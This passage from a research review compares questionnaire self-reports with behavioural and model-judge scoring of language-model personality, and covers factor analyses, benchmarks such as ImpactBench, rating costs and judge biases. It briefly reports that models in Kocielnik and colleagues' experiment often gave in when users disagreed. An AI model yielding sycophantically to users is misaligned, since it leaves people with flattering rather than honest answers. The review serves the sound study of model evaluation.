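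The experiment doesn't show whether the problem is self-description itself or the survey format. On the same 12 kinds of behaviour, the models' rankings from the statements were unrelated to their rankings from the scenarios, with an average correlation of −.07. The two kinds of self-description matched each other as poorly as they matched the models' behaviour. Trait scores from scenario tests such as TRAIT may therefore be a poor guide to scores from statements. Kocielnik and colleagues' questions about planned behaviour matched behaviour better, but mostly when the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

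The behavioural test also had gaps. Raters judged each response with one statement per factor, although the responsiveness scale has 29 items. For any given factor, most of the 20 requests were meant to test other factors, and a request for restaurant recommendations is unlikely to bring out guardedness. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose to .35 on the four requests meant to bring out guardedness, but fell to −.42 on the four for responsiveness. The average over all five factors was .01. These figures rest on only six to nine ratings per model, so neither change is firm evidence.

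Scoring mistakes can matter as much as the choice of traits. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras failed to reverse-score some items, and the resulting guardedness scores correlated at −.42 with the correct ones. That version reported a positive link between self-reported and observed guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected the error.

### What 25 models can establish

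The average correlation of .09 has a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18, so a moderate average correlation is unlikely. The results for single factors are much less certain, with intervals extending roughly .35 to .45 on either side. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 for verbosity would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 models come from the same developers, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

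The sample is even less adequate for a factor analysis. With 25 respondents, two unrelated statements have about a 5% chance of correlating at .40 or more in either direction. The 240 statements form 28,680 pairs, so about 1,400 would correlate that strongly by chance.

Contreras checked the factors by deriving them from 15 of the runs and again from the other 15. The loadings matched closely, with Tucker's congruence coefficient at .957 or higher:

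φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are an item's loadings in the two analyses, and φ is 1 when the two sets are proportional. Both halves used the same 25 models, which gave nearly the same answers each time, so a chance resemblance between two items in the first half would appear again in the second. This check shows that the models' answers are stable, but it doesn't show whether another 25 models would produce the same factors.

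A better check left out one developer at a time. Whichever developer was left out, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed with their original factor. Verbosity changed the most, and its coefficient fell to .61 without OpenAI's four models.

The five factors also fit the data poorly on the comparative fit index, the measure that counted against the Big Five. They scored .53 in a strict analysis, the same as GPT-4's answers to the BFI-2 in Sühr and colleagues' study. The index tends to fall as a questionnaire gets longer, and it rose to .81 when Contreras kept only six items per factor. Contreras chose five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine, although a standard procedure had suggested 19, many of them small.

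Items from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour ended up in responsiveness, which Contreras describes as a broad "good assistant" factor. A questionnaire written for AI systems can therefore still pick up the general desirability that seems to merge most of the Big Five traits. Deference has a problem similar to that of the Dark Triad traits, because all 25 models scored below 2 out of 5.

### Old traits under new names?

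Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, object that factors found this way may be familiar traits with new labels. They cite an earlier ten-dimension model of chatbot personality in which three dimensions (approachable, social-inclined and social-assisting) resemble agreeableness. Splitting one trait into three makes it harder to use what researchers already know about it.

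Contreras's comparison with the BFI-44 can't establish whether the new factors overlap with the Big Five. None of the 25 correlations between them was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but with so few models, a correlation had to reach about .59 to be significant. The largest, between boldness and extraversion, was .53. Both of these scales relied mainly on items where agreeing raises the score, so a habit of agreeing could have raised both scores.

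Deference correlated at −.42 with agreeableness, whereas one would expect a positive correlation if deference were agreeableness renamed. The negative correlation could be due to chance. Testing the objection properly would take more models and balanced scales. An evaluator could then check whether the new scores predict behaviour that the Big Five scores don't.

### How people perceive a chatbot

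Dregger and colleagues combine human and machine traits in their original model, which has seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. It omits neuroticism and openness, which experts had considered less relevant to chatbots. They treat a chatbot's personality as the impression its behaviour makes on users, so people fill in the questionnaire about the chatbot.

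Three experiments with 395 people in total used a mock-up chatbot and two working systems based on language models. Factor analyses of the ratings partly supported agreeableness and conscientiousness as traits of chatbots. Extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension, but some machine-specific dimensions did. Changing a chatbot's personality affected how satisfied people were, whether they intended to keep using it and how strongly they felt they were dealing with a social being.

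In the third experiment, the BFI-2 had poor reliability and no interpretable factor structure. People gave the answers, so language models' habits in filling in questionnaires can't explain this. A more likely cause is that many items don't apply to a chatbot. Experts in an earlier study had judged many BFI-2 items invalid for machines. Someone who has to guess how a chatbot feels may answer related items inconsistently, which would make it hard for a factor analysis to group them.

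Rewriting the items may not be enough, since Zierahn and colleagues found that even well-adapted items did not produce the five traits. Dregger and colleagues conclude that researchers must test the traits as well as the wording. Their own questionnaire needs the same testing. The experiments covered only a few chatbots and averaged about 130 people each, so the new dimensions could partly reflect these particular systems or differences between the raters.

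### Scoring what models write

A developer who wants to know how an assistant behaves can score its responses instead of asking it to describe itself. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides free software for this. The paper cites an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that drew complaints for its long, emoji-filled answers, a change the software could detect.

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) scored leading models on 144 traits without relying on the models' descriptions of themselves. They used Elo ratings, which turn many pairwise comparisons into one scale. All the models came across as systematic, methodical and analytical, and showed little of traits such as remorsefulness and sycophancy. This is better evidence of a shared assistant style than matching questionnaire scores. But a model that doesn't sound sycophantic in an ordinary answer may still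 give in when a user disagrees, as the models in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment often did.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-PersonalityBench in October 2026 to score models' style from their responses. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its main index, which combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. AA-PersonalityBench is not one of them, so a model's style score does not affect its position in the index.

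Other evaluators score specific behaviour without grouping it into traits. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a model judge to score 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. The models' scores spanned 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harmful behaviour and 15.9 points for helpful behaviour. Observing models' behaviour can therefore reveal large differences where their self-descriptions look alike. The rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so the results don't reduce to one general "safe" trait.

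### Cost, comparability and biased judges

Contreras collected about 100 times as many questionnaire answers as written responses. Each questionnaire answer was a single number that a program could score, but people had to read and rate the written responses. The 151 raters received $2.50 each, about $378 in total, for 906 ratings, or about 36 per model.

More ratings would make the scores more reliable. With n times as many, a reliability of r becomes

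nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Raising the reliability of the guardedness ratings from .62 to .80 would take about 2.5 times as many ratings and cost roughly $930. Verbosity started at .31 and would need nearly nine times as many, for about $3,400. These sums are small for a company that releases a major model, but they would add up if it tested every update in several languages.

Questionnaire scores seem easier to compare across studies because everyone can use the same items, though identical items don't guarantee comparable scores. Behavioural scores depend on the requests, the raters and the models in the comparison, but evaluators can control much of this by reusing the same requests and fixing the scale. In one of its benchmarks, for example, Artificial Analysis anchors the ratings by setting one version of GPT-5.5 to 1,000, and always uses the same judge for a given check.

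Model judges make behavioural tests cheaper but introduce biases. In Contreras's data, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Contreras takes this as a sign that model judges rely too much on length. But much of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings, which had a reliability of .31. Correcting for that noise raises the human correlation to .79 (.44/√.31), close to the judges' .87.

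The responsiveness results are more worrying. Models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's, or .26 after correction for noise. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that the judges and the models may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant, and would not have been significant after a correction for testing all five factors. If the difference is real, a developer who checked a questionnaire only against model judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked.

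Using several judges reduces some biases but not those they share. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different developers to limit favouritism towards models from the same family. Contreras also used judges from three developers and did not let any judge rate models from its own developer. The link with self-reports still appeared.

The remedy is to compare model judges with people on each trait. In ImpactBench, a majority of experts agreed with the model judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa was .667, which means agreement was two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement on one trait may not carry over to another. In Contreras's study, ratings by people and model judges correlated at .63 on guardedness but only .25 on deference, so the same judges could be useful for measuring guardedness but nearly useless for measuring deference.
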